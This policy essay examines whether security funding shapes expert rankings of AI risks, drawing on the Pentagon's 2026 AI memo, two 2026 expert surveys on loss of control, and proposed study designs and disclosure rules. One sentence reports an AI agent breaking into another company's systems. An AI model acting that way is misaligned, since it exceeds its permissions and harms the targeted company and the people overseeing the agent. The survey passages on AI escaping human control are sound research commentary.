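Hegseth set out AI priorities for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, in a January 2026 memo to its senior leaders. He accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He also describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" and wants an "AI-first" force.

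The instructions that follow give this ranking practical effect:

- The department's AI office must arrange for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and this becomes a main criterion for buying them.
- A monthly board can waive any requirement that isn't in law. Hegseth names testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers".
- New contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, so a developer cannot forbid a use that the law permits.
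- Within 90 days, the AI office must set benchmarks for "model objectivity", because Hegseth wants no models with "ideological 'tuning'".

The first rule would disadvantage a company that needs two months after release to check how its model behaves in military conditions. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the Pentagon is offering its suppliers a reward for choosing less safety.

The memo doesn't define "alignment", so it is less clear what Hegseth meant by it. According to a note in *Off Target*, the department's AI office defines it as a measure of whether models represent "human preferences or values". The department also promises to "eradicate woke DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) from military AI in its press release on the strategy, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. Hegseth may therefore have been thinking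 partly of political values, not only of systems that pursue the wrong goals, but suppliers have the same deadlines whichever he meant.

The memo also never names China, only "adversaries" and "the enemy", though classified annexes may be more specific. Its main concern is that the American military will adopt AI too slowly. This is close to rival-capability risk but doesn't depend on any particular estimate of what China can do.

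Other parts of the government have asked for more caution. The defense authorization act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess AI models and to form a senior committee on policy for advanced AI. It also requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before they buy them. Defense leaders, Congress and government engineers may want different things from security funding, so a think tank that wants to work on misalignment could still find an official with a legal duty to consider it.

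The memo governs how the department buys and uses AI, and doesn't cover which research grants to approve. It is good evidence of what the department's leaders prefer. If it influences outside experts, it will probably do so by shaping what they expect those leaders to welcome.

*Off Target* appeared ten weeks later and may be an example of this. Withers, Kim and Chiu quote Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment and call the urgency behind it appropriate. They spend the rest of the report arguing that alignment will matter more and more, and mention that disagreements about it contributed to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026. The text doesn't show whether they agree that the military should hurry or judged that officials would stop reading a report that began by contradicting the secretary.

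### Topics are easier to change than opinions

When Kyle announced that bias was no longer part of an institute's remit, its researchers did not necessarily come to think that bias mattered less. Someone who moved from testing for discrimination to testing for fraud might consider the new work less important, or might have wanted the change for years. Nobody appears to have surveyed the staff of these institutions before and after their priorities changed. Publications would be a poor substitute for a survey, because researchers write about what their employer has asked them to study.

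The cases are also less independent than they look. The Trump administration was responsible for the new American center, the Pentagon's strategy and the end of Minerva, and Kyle made both British decisions within five months. Two governments were acting on their political programs, and one was watching the other. Only the Turing Institute and the Minerva grantees were outsiders who depended on government money. The two AI institutes were part of their governments, which can reassign their own employees without using funding to pressure them.

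Within those limits, the changes followed a pattern. Fairness or bias stopped being a priority at both the British and American AI institutes. Both maintained or increased support for work on cyberattacks and weapons. Work on loss of control remained well supported in Britain, but less clearly so in the United States. This fits the expectation that a security agency will neglect domestic harms more readily than misalignment. It does not show that security funding makes experts worry about China, because only the American center was explicitly instructed to study rivals.

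A change of topic can still affect the advice governments receive later, through perspective filtering. Suppose the Turing Institute fills its vacancies with defense specialists for five years while its health and housing researchers find jobs elsewhere. A minister who then asks the institute about the greatest risks of AI will hear more about hostile states than a minister would have heard in 2024, even if none of its past or present researchers has changed their mind.

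## What surveys of security professionals and AI experts show

A confidential survey is a better guide to what experts believe than publications are. Two surveys published in 2026 asked experts about the dangers of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 people, most of them current or former US officials. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries.

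Neither publication mentions asking respondents who paid for their work, so neither can show whether funding changed anyone's mind. But the IST survey provides some evidence against the simple idea that careers and money in national security lead people to dismiss loss of control. The median respondent among the security professionals it surveyed gave AI a 33 percent chance of operating outside human control within ten years (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*).

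### What the security professionals feared

Eighty-seven percent of the respondents had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Of those, 47 percent had served in the Defense Department, 36 percent in the State Department and 21 percent in the intelligence agencies. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, they answered more than 70 questions, one of which asked them to rank the top three threats from AI to US national security. The most common choices were:

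- adversarial misuse, for example to make biological or cyber weapons (72 percent)
- automated disinformation (51 percent)
- security holes in AI systems (39 percent)
- humans gradually ceding agency to AI (39 percent).

The list supports the critics less than it first appears to. "Adversarial misuse" ranks first and the item closest to loss of control ties for third, but adversarial misuse is not quite the same as rival-capability risk. The adversary could be China or a small group of terrorists, and the examples are weapons someone might use rather than the loss of America's technological lead.

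A separate question about military AI did include a rival's progress as a concern. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues gave each concern three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, then averaged the scores. AI that speeds up military decisions until commanders cannot keep up ranked first, and 62 percent of respondents put it in their top three. Fully autonomous weapons that kill without human authorization ranked second, and adversaries' AI eroding American technological superiority ranked third.

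People from the security establishment worried more about losing command of military AI than about losing a technological edge. But their top two concerns could both arise without misalignment. A system that picks targets too fast for a general to follow may be doing what its designers intended, and the pressure to build it may come from fear of a faster enemy.

Respondents' estimates of the chance of losing control of AI varied widely. The middle half ranged from 15 to 75 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. They were much less worried about mass death. Only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent, so many of them must imagine a loss of control that falls far short of catastrophe. Some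 described human oversight gradually eroding as people hand over tasks and forget how to do them.

They also largely expected powerful AI soon, which is one of the premises that can lead people to rank loss of control higher. The median best guess was 2032 for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field and 2038 for AI that greatly surpasses people, though 20 respondents said the latter would never happen.

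### The 61 percent

Respondents estimated how likely an AI-caused catastrophe was by 2050 and said how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. In the most quoted result, 61 percent put the risk at or above their own limit.

Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a concrete answer to both questions, so the 61 percent is 34 people. Of these, 25 chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, and nine chose the same range for both. Someone who chose the same range might think the risk is 2 percent and accept up to 4 percent, since both fall in the range from 1 to just under 5 percent. So only the 25, or 45 percent of the 56, clearly thought AI was too dangerous by their own standard. A chart title in the report's appendix wrongly says that "most" put the risk above their limit.

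The result still counts against the idea that security professionals will accept any danger in order to lead. Of those who answered the question about limits, 35 percent would accept only a chance of catastrophe below 1 percent. But 12 percent would accept a chance of 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name a figure.

The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), made some results sound stronger or changed their meaning. It says that 33 percent of respondents "expected" AI to escape human control within ten years. In the report, 33 percent is the median probability, so half the respondents gave that figure or a higher one. A quarter answered 75 percent or more, so the share who thought loss of control more likely than not must be between a quarter and a half. The press release also gives the 61 percent figure without mentioning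 that it covers only 56 people.

*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the survey's lead author, said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. A median of 33 percent does not support that. She also described the 61 percent as a judgment about humans losing control, but the question covered any catastrophe caused by AI, which could include an attack by people using it.

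### Speed, safety and China

The policy answers give little evidence that the profession is eager to race. When asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38 percent of respondents chose a balance, 32 percent leaned toward safety and 29 percent leaned toward speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as slightly skewed toward caution, but the gap would disappear if two people switched from safety to speed. The difference is clearer among the strongest answers, with 12 percent wanting to strongly prioritize safety and only 2 percent speed.

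Only 10 percent wanted developers to concentrate on AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind most likely to be hard to control. The other three combinations of purpose and autonomy each drew 22 to 28 percent.

Fifty-four percent expected AI to make escalation between the United States and China more likely, and 7 percent expected it to make escalation less likely. An analyst could expect escalation without fearing that China will win, because both countries may rush unreliable systems into service. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while 10 percent were opposed. Most of those who wrote their own answer gave conditional support. The respondents' greatest diplomatic concern was the absence of international rules for military AI, yet they rated international coordination as the least effective way to prevent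 a catastrophe.

The survey was unlikely to capture concern about domestic harms, because its main question was about threats to national security. The closest evidence comes from answers to a question about which uses of AI should be off-limits. Ninety-six percent said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 52 percent would rule out AI in mass surveillance, the lowest figure for any proposed limit. This could mean that security professionals care less about surveillance than about accidental war, or that some of them consider surveillance a legitimate tool of their work.

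In written comments, some respondents emphasized winning the competition and others wanted to put resources into arms control. Several worried that officials lacked the technical skill to check what AI companies told them, which let the companies shape policy for profit. In the published comments, no respondent accused defense agencies of buying opinions, which is the usual concern in this debate. However, people who had spent their careers in those agencies might be slow to notice such influence.

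### Who answered, and who paid for the survey

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and paid $150 to each person who finished. This produced a convenience sample, made up of people the researchers could reach rather than people drawn at random from the whole profession. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say it probably overrepresents people who already consider AI an important issue. Of the respondents, 85 percent worked on AI risks and opportunities in their jobs.

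This weakness affects the results that count against a funding effect. An official who regards runaway AI as science fiction has less reason to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering questions about it. If every respondent answered the question on loss of control, the 87 percent who put the chance at 10 percent or higher were about 97 people, or 28 percent of those invited. The views of the 239 people who did not respond are unknown.

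In the foreword, IST's chief executive Philip Reiner and the retired general Jack Shanahan write that the sample size was meant to avoid bias in the group in either direction. A larger sample reduces random error, but it cannot correct for bias in who agrees to take part.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, paid for the survey and was a partner in the project. In 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. It therefore had an interest in showing that generals and diplomats fear losing control of AI, which is the opposite of the interest that critics attribute to defense funders. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and some of the published figures, such as the low estimates of extinction, are awkward for the Future of Life Institute. Still, the choice of topic was a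 kind of perspective filtering. The survey covers loss of control, catastrophe and acceptable risk because IST and its funder wanted to know about them.

The design could also have influenced the answers. Everyone saw the options in the same order, and people tend to pick items near the top of a list. Sixteen respondents answered in an interview, where they may have wanted to sound responsible.

The survey opened shortly after Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find software flaws, and these announcements may also have raised concern about cyberattacks. It closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into another company's systems, so that incident cannot explain the high estimates of loss of control.

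### What the AI experts rated

The survey by Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons in between. The panel gave its first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

For each of 24 risks, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), over the next five years. The mean severity is the average level, weighted by those points. Three risks tied for first place if governments and companies carried on as before:

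| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Risks with the same mean can have different chances of catastrophe. For example, one expert might assign 5, 10, 35, 30 and 20 points to the five levels, and another 0, 5, 45, 45 and 5. Both have a mean of 3.5, but the first sees a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and the second only 5 percent. The surveyed experts seem to have considered competitive dynamics more certain to cause serious harm, and weapons more likely to cause catastrophe. The order within the top five means little because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth.

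The experts' comments confirm that they took "competitive dynamics" to mean the hazards of racing. One compared AI developers to car and chemical companies that sold products they knew to be harmful. Another attributed a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide to competition for users' attention. A third suggested that developers could form a jointly owned insurance company and police one another. None of the five published comments on this item expresses concern about China winning, and only one mentions tension between countries.

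The panel also thought racing was among the easier dangers to reduce. With practical, affordable precautions, it expected the chance that racing would cause a catastrophe to fall by 10 percentage points, to 7 percent. Even with such precautions, the chance stayed above 10 percent for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. Two or three of those five would count as domestic harms in most countries.

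Misalignment did not rank in the top five. The experts estimated about a 17 percent chance that AI pursuing its own goals would cause catastrophic harm without new precautions. This figure somewhat understates their concern, because the definition of dangerous capabilities also covers harm done by misaligned systems.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked about the two meanings of "race" separately. One question was whether an AI arms race between the United States and China would lead to war, and another was whether some countries would gain an advantage in AI that tilted world power toward authoritarian governments. Someone worried only about losing the race could give a high answer to the second question and a low one to the first. The Delphi panelists could not answer separately in this way.

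The panel's experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, and just 68 of the 272 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. People who study racing may do so because it alarms them, and those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. The bank has an obvious interest in fraud and security but little reason to care whether experts rank China above misalignment, and Saeri and colleagues say that it had no influence on the data or conclusions.

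### Comparing the two groups

It is tempting to treat the Delphi panel as a control group that shows what experts think without security careers or funding. The two surveys differ too much for that:

| | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 111, all based in the US | 272, from 37 countries |
| Government experience | 87% had served in the US government | 5% of those who named an employer worked for a government |
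| Question about top concerns | Threats from AI to US national security | AI risks most likely to cause harm by 2030 |
| Most common choice | Adversarial misuse (72%) | Weapons and cyberattacks (27%) |
| Meaning of catastrophe | More than 10 million deaths by 2050 | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in damage or comparable harm by 2030 |
| Funder | Future of Life Institute | Commonwealth Bank of Australia |

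The percentages for the top concerns are not comparable, because a threat can get a much higher percentage just by being on a shorter list. When people choose three items from 24, the average item gets at most 12.5 percent, so 27 percent is more than twice the average. If a list had only eight items, the average would be 37.5 percent, and 72 percent would be a little less than twice that.

The estimates of catastrophe aren't directly comparable either, because they use different definitions. A cyberattack that killed nobody but cost $150 billion would count as a catastrophe for the Delphi panel but not for the security professionals. The panel's higher figures therefore don't show that AI experts are more frightened.

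The order of concerns is safer to compare than the percentages. Both groups most often chose the deliberate use of AI for attacks, and both put disinformation near the top. Since AI experts from universities and companies around the world also put attacks first, a security career is probably not needed to explain why American officials do. The clearest difference is power centralization, which the AI experts chose second most often. But people asked about threats to national security are unlikely to mention the power of large companies, so the wording of the question could account for the whole gap.

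Tkeshelashvili and colleagues themselves make a weaker comparison when they write that AI experts share their respondents' concern about information warfare. They base this on the Delphi panel's rating of "information" as one of the most vulnerable sectors, but in that study the sector is an industry made up of publishers, broadcasters, phone companies and data processors. Experts could consider that industry vulnerable because phone companies are exposed to hackers, so the rating is weak evidence that they worry about propaganda.

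The groups also overlap. Tkeshelashvili, Janet Egan of CNAS and Elie Alhajjar of RAND are among the Delphi study's many named contributors, most of whom joined as experts. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Delphi team, reports that the panel included staff from the British and Korean AI safety institutes. Nearly half of the panelists who named an employer worked at universities, and some of them may hold defense grants.

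A comparison within either survey would avoid many of these problems, because everyone in it answered the same questions. IST recorded each person's sector, expertise and government service, and the Delphi team recorded the type of employer, but neither publication breaks down its main results by these categories. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that views on AI's greatest opportunity differed by profession, with a majority who wanted to prevent conflict and a vocal minority who wanted American primacy. They give no numbers and do not say which professions took which side.

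Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who contributed to the IST survey, said at the launch that the respondents agreed more about AI and biological weapons than the people she talks to who build biological AI models or work in laboratories. Of the 25 who answered that part of the survey, 33 percent thought AI already made such weapons meaningfully easier to develop, and another 37 percent expected it to within two or three years. If her informal comparison is right, security specialists may see more danger from attackers than biologists do. This could be because they know more about attackers or because they know less about how hard it is to grow and spread a pathogen.

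### Does the race framing move opinion?

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American attitudes, tested whether arguments about an AI arms race with China change what people want. People were randomly assigned to consider different arguments, so any systematic difference in their later answers must come from the arguments and not from earlier beliefs. The researchers concluded that warning people about the danger of an arms race is not enough, and that the warning has to explain the policy trade-offs. The experiment tested members of the public who read a short text. An expert who has studied China for 20 years might not react to a paragraph at all, but their views could still change after years of working for one funder.

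Opinion polls are weaker evidence because different people answer each one, but they show how much the results depend on the question. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes a survey that asked people to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. RAND concluded that the public broadly agreed with the White House's view of AI as a race for dominance. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 poll that asked voters to choose rather than rate, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. A year earlier, Change Research surveyed 2,299 voters and found that a majority favored stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive.

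These results are consistent with each other. A voter can rate the importance of American leadership nine out of ten and still refuse to give up safety rules for it. The same is true of experts, so a survey that covered only how much they think it matters to stay ahead of China would overstate their eagerness to race.

Groups that commission polls can also have a stake in the results. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups that wants to protect copyright from AI companies. The poll found more support for limits on AI and for copyright than for the view that America must lead China in technology.

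Political party also makes a large difference. In June 2026, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats told the Pew Research Center (2026) that being the leader in AI was important. If experts divide the same way, and if defense-funded institutions employ more Republicans than universities do, staff at those institutions would rank China higher even if the funding had no effect on their views.

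## How to test for a funding effect and limit it in expert panels

Researchers could test whether security funding affects how experts rank AI's dangers by asking the same experts for their rankings and who pays them. The two surveys from 2026 apparently asked only about the dangers. A useful study would also need to find out what each expert thought before receiving funding, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether the funding changed experts' views or went to experts who already held them.

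### What to record

For each expert, the researchers would need to know:

- the share of salary that comes from each kind of funder, such as defense agencies, companies that sell to them, foundations and universities
- any government service, with dates
- whether the expert has a security clearance, and since when
- discipline
- nationality
- how the expert ranked the risks before the funding began.

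Many analysts couldn't say what share of their salary comes from security funders, but their employer's finance office could work it out. Suppose a foundation grant pays half of an analyst's salary and the think tank's general funds pay the rest. If a fifth of the general funds come from arms makers, 10 percent of the analyst's salary comes from security funders.

It is hard to establish what experts thought about AI risk before they were funded. Old publications help, but many people hadn't written about AI before their first grant. It would be better to survey people early, for instance when they apply for a fellowship, and again later. The survey should list a rival getting ahead, racing, loss of control and domestic harms as separate items. Questions about funding should come last so they don't affect the answers about risk.

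### A simple regression

A regression estimates how an outcome varies with one factor when others stay the same. A basic version would be:

*Y* = *a* + *bF* + *cP* + *dG* + *eK* + *fD* + *gN* + *hV* + *u*

- *Y* is 1 if the expert ranks rival-capability risk first, and 0 otherwise.
- *a* is the starting level for an expert who scores zero on everything else.
- *F* is the share of salary from security funding, from 0 to 1, and *b* is the effect the study is looking for.
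- *P* is the share from foundations. All other income serves as the baseline.
- *G* is 1 for experts who have worked in government, and *K* is 1 for those with a clearance.
- *D* and *N* stand for discipline and nationality. In practice each needs several yes-or-no terms, one per category.
- *V* is 1 if the expert already ranked rival states first before the funding began.
- *u* is everything the researchers didn't measure.

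If *b* were 0.15, an expert funded entirely by security sources would be 15 percentage points more likely to rank rivals first than a similar expert with no such funding.

In the invented example of 200 analysts, 70 of the 100 with security funding and 40 of the 100 without it ranked rivals first, so *b* is 0.30 without controls, whatever the cause. Controlling for earlier views leaves *b* at 0.30 if the funding changed analysts' views, but reduces it to zero if funders hired people who already agreed with them. Controlling for government service reduces it to zero if that service explains the gap.

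In real data, random mistakes in recording experts' earlier views would leave some selection in *b* and make it too large. If experts misremember their old views as matching their present ones, *b* will be too small. A defense-funded job may also be the reason someone has a security clearance. Controlling for a clearance obtained that way would hide any funding effect that comes from access to secret information, so the researchers should control only for clearances that predate the funding. The formula also leaves out political party, although Republicans put more weight on American leadership in AI.

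Even a perfect estimate of *b* would miss perspective filtering, because analysts who lost their grants and left the field won't be in the survey. To detect filtering, researchers would have to record who enters and leaves the field and what they believed when they did.

### How many experts it would take

To compare two equal groups, the number needed in each is roughly:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

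Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of each group that rank rivals first. The 7.84 reflects two common standards: an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of that size (the study's power), and a 5 percent chance of reporting a gap when there is none. If 40 percent of experts without security funding rank rivals first, the smallest gaps that a study could reliably detect are:

| Experts in each group | Smallest detectable gap |
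|---|---|
| 55 | 26 points |
| 136 | 17 points |
| 385 | 10 points |

If the 111 people in a survey the size of IST's divided evenly into two groups of about 55, the survey could still easily miss a gap of 10 or 15 points between them. Finding no significant difference would therefore be weak evidence that no gap exists. Real groups are seldom even. In IST's survey, about 97 respondents had worked for the government and 14 had not, so comparing them could reliably detect only a gap of nearly 40 points or more.

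Adding controls can further increase the sample size a study needs. If government service and the other controls predict half of the variation in funding, the study needs about twice as many people, unless the controls also explain much of the variation in opinion.

### Following the money over time

Surveying the same people before and after a grant controls for every difference between them that stays constant, such as temperament or training. It also takes fewer people. If experts' answers in the two years correlate at 0.8, about 150 experts per group would be enough to detect a 10-point gap.

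A study that surveys experts before and after they receive funding needs a comparison group. Suppose the share of newly funded experts who rank foreign rivals as the top AI risk rises from 40 to 55 percent in two years, while the share among experts without new grants rises from 40 to 50 percent. News about China could account for 10 points of the increase, which leaves 5 for the funding. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new grants. Someone already becoming more worried about China may be more likely to apply for a defense grant, so the researchers should check whether the groups' views were diverging before the grants.

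Researchers can also test for a funding effect when grants end, especially when a funder cuts a whole program and not just the analysts it dislikes. Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute told the Human Rights Foundation that the Trump administration had slashed government funding of think tanks. Researchers could check whether the analysts who lost money changed their views. Even if they didn't, the money might have influenced them earlier, because people often keep opinions after the original reason for them is gone.

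### Narrow winners and losers

Grant competitions allow a better comparison. Reviewers rank the proposals and the funder pays for as many as it can afford, so the applicants just above the cutoff differ little from those just below it. Both groups wanted the money, and luck may have decided who got it. If the narrow winners later worry more about rival states than the narrow losers do, the grant is probably the cause.

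*Science Utopia?* (2026) tried this design on simulated researchers run by language models, in three artificial worlds of 500 agents each, to test whether narrowly winning a grant led to more funding later. The estimate was −1.5 units, but plausible values ranged from −14.5 to +11.5, which shows how imprecise such comparisons can be when few applicants fall near the cutoff. The analysis also followed only applicants who kept competing for three years. A study of AI experts that did the same would leave out applicants who lost and quit, and so would miss much of the perspective filtering.

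Economists have used related methods to measure how real grants affect researchers' output, but not their opinions. *Political Hegemony, Imitation Isomorphism, and Project Familiarity* (2024) examined 9,501 grants to American social scientists. It used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect who gets a grant but should not otherwise affect the outcome. It found that funding increased the scholars' output and citations. One instrument was a scholar's power within academia, which might help someone publish even without a grant, so the result depends on a debatable assumption.

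For AI policy, the main obstacle is getting the data, because defense agencies would have to share their rankings of all applicants, including the ones they rejected. The method also can't be used for a company's gift to a think tank, since nobody competes for it under published rules. A funder could create a true experiment by drawing lots among equally good proposals. The idea is plausible, and *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020), which deals with Swiss grants, cites an article that argues for a modified lottery.

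### Anonymous answers and signed work

None of these designs separates what experts believe from what they are willing to say. To detect self-censorship, researchers could compare each expert's anonymous answers with their signed publications, linking the two with a code that a third party keeps. If defense-funded experts worry about loss of control in private but seldom write about it, while other experts write about what worries them, the defense-funded experts may be censoring themselves, or their employers may have assigned them different topics.

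An experiment could rule out the second explanation. The researchers would tell a random half of the experts that their answers will appear under their names. Suppose 30 percent of defense-funded experts rank loss of control first when anonymous but only 18 percent do when named, while the share among other experts falls from 30 to 27 percent. The extra drop of 9 points would suggest self-censorship linked to the funding. Reliably detecting it would take about 740 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 3,000 in total, and there may not be that many specialists in AI policy. The comparison with publications provides weaker evidence but is much more practical.

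### Choosing and weighting a panel

A government that needs advice this year can't wait for such studies, but the organizer of an expert panel can keep funding from deciding the result unnoticed. Take an invented panel of 100, of whom 60 have defense funding:

| | Rival-capability risk first | Loss of control first | Domestic harms first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with defense funding | 33 | 18 | 9 |
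| 40 without | 12 | 18 | 10 |
| Whole panel | 45 | 36 | 19 |
| If 20 had defense funding and 80 did not | 35 | 42 | 23 |

The actual panel ranks rival states first. If it had 20 defense-funded members and opinion within each group were split the same way, it would rank loss of control first. Loss of control moves ahead of rival states when the defense-funded share falls below 37.5 percent.

Organizers can limit a funding effect by setting quotas before they send invitations. They might give defense-funded experts at most a third of the seats and reserve some of those seats for people who never worked in government, so that funding and career don't overlap completely. Small quotas make each group's results less precise, since the margin of error on a percentage can exceed 20 points in a group of 20.

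Reweighting corrects the balance afterwards. For the panel of 60 defense-funded experts and 40 others to count as 20 and 80, each defense-funded answer gets a weight of one-third (20/60) and each other answer gets a weight of 2 (80/40). The totals then match the bottom row of the table. But the result is only about as precise as an unweighted survey of 60 people, because 40 of the 100 panelists carry 80% of the weight.

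Neither method can establish the right share of defense-funded experts. Nobody has a census of AI experts, and a panel that matched one would reproduce any filtering that had already happened. Giving defense-funded experts less weight may also reduce the influence of the people who know most about China's military. Publishing each group's results separately is therefore probably the most useful step. The organizer can also report the share at which the ranking flips, so that readers can decide whether it matters.

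In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues noted that some panelists might work for organizations with a stake in AI policy, and said that reporting anonymous answers only in aggregate limited the influence of individual interests. That works against one panelist with an unusual interest, but averaging can't cancel a bias that many panelists share. Organizers of Delphi studies should also publish each group's first-round answers, because the majority may persuade the rest in later rounds.

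### Disclosure laws

Most proposals for think tanks would make them disclose their donors, but the bills in Congress concern foreign money. The U.S. Senate's *Think Tank Transparency Act* would have made think tanks and university policy centers report foreign gifts that reached $10,000 in a year. They would also have had to submit their contracts with foreign funders and the resulting research, and to name the relevant funder on written testimony. Violators would have faced penalties of at least $1,000 a day. Such a law would have let the public read the contract for the UAE's drone study at CNAS, which instead came to light through hackers.

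Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Think Tank Transparency Act in March 2023, and it went to the Judiciary Committee the same day. Congress Docket (2023) lists no action after that, so the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Nobody appears to have revived it under the same name.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Foreign Funding Transparency Act* (2026) has advanced further but would require less detail. The Ways and Means Committee approved it in July 2026 and reported it to the full House in August. EY's *House Ways and Means Committee advances legislation on exempt-organization transparency* (2026) explains that nonprofits above a certain size would report their total foreign contributions, with separate figures only for "countries of concern". Unless the UAE counted as one, its $250,000 would be reported only as part of the total.

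Neither bill would reveal funding from Lockheed Martin or the Pentagon. The Quincy Institute wants a law covering every corporate, US government and foreign government donor above $10,000. That would include arms makers but apparently not individuals, so Eric Schmidt's personal gift to CNAS could stay private.

The U.S. House's "Truth in Testimony" rule already requires outside experts who testify to disclose federal grants, federal contracts and payments from foreign governments if they relate to the hearing and date from the past 36 months. Witnesses must also say whether they are directors or advisers of an organization with an interest in the subject, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). A think tank witness would therefore have to report a Pentagon contract on military AI, but not a gift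 from a weapons manufacturer.

Some witnesses disclose more than the form requires. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, for example, listed Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics as funders when he testified about a Pentagon drone program. Others leave the form incomplete or don't file it, and the Quincy Institute points out that witnesses can avoid the rule by testifying in a personal capacity. The Senate has no equivalent form.

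### When disclosure backfires

Even complete disclosure may not lead to better advice. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) had 97 advisers help 97 guessers estimate how many dots in a large grid were filled in. The advisers knew the answer, while the guessers saw only a small corner of the grid. Guessers earned money for accuracy, but advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When advisers had to disclose this conflict, 67 percent gave inflated advice, compared with 33 percent when it stayed secret. Guesses were too high by about 100 dots with disclosure and 14 without it.

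*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) gives two reasons why disclosure can fail to correct for a conflict of interest. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict feel freer to exaggerate, and may also exaggerate to offset the skepticism they expect. Their audience also doesn't discount the advice enough. A later replication by Sah confirmed that disclosure makes advisers more biased, but found little or no effect on the people they advised. Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found that people worried that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation.

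The results changed when advisers could decline the conflict of interest. In a second experiment by Sah and Loewenstein, 63 percent of advisers accepted the conflicted payment if it would stay secret, but 33 percent did if they had to disclose it. Their advice was on average 8 dots too high with disclosure and 62 dots too high without it. In a third experiment, voluntary disclosure worked about as well as compulsory disclosure, provided that guessers learned when an adviser had chosen not to disclose.

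Experiments with dots and gift cards differ greatly from a Senate hearing, where experts have reputations to protect. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers thought the professional norm was to put clients first, and increased it where they thought the norm was to look after themselves. Think tanks have no shared code of ethics like the ones journalists use, according to On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?*, so it is hard to predict how disclosure would affect their analysts.

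Still, the experiments suggest that disclosure is more useful for institutions than for individual analysts. A think tank's managers can refuse a donor they would rather not disclose. An analyst whose salary depends on that donor usually can't refuse the money, so their position is more like that of the advisers who exaggerated.

### Refusing donors and mixing them

Refusing money from certain donors removes a conflict of interest rather than just disclosing it, but outsiders need a way to verify the refusal. The Heritage Foundation says it turns down money from the defense industry but does not publish a list of corporate donors. RAND refuses money from arms makers but still depends on the Pentagon, their main customer. A ban can also lead donors to give through less visible routes. In a British survey experiment, *The UK public's trust in tobacco industry involvement in science*, people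 trusted tobacco-funded research more when the money came through a third party. A think tank that refuses a contractor's gift should therefore ask where its other donors get their money.

Mixed funding protects analysts only if their own program has several kinds of funder. Managers could limit how much of each program's budget comes from one kind of funder, and use unrestricted money to keep a program going for a year or two after a donor leaves. Publishing each program's funding sources would let outsiders see whether managers had done so. But disclosure doesn't guarantee independence. The Berggruen Institute gets all its money from a single donor, yet it has one of the Quincy Institute's top scores for transparency.
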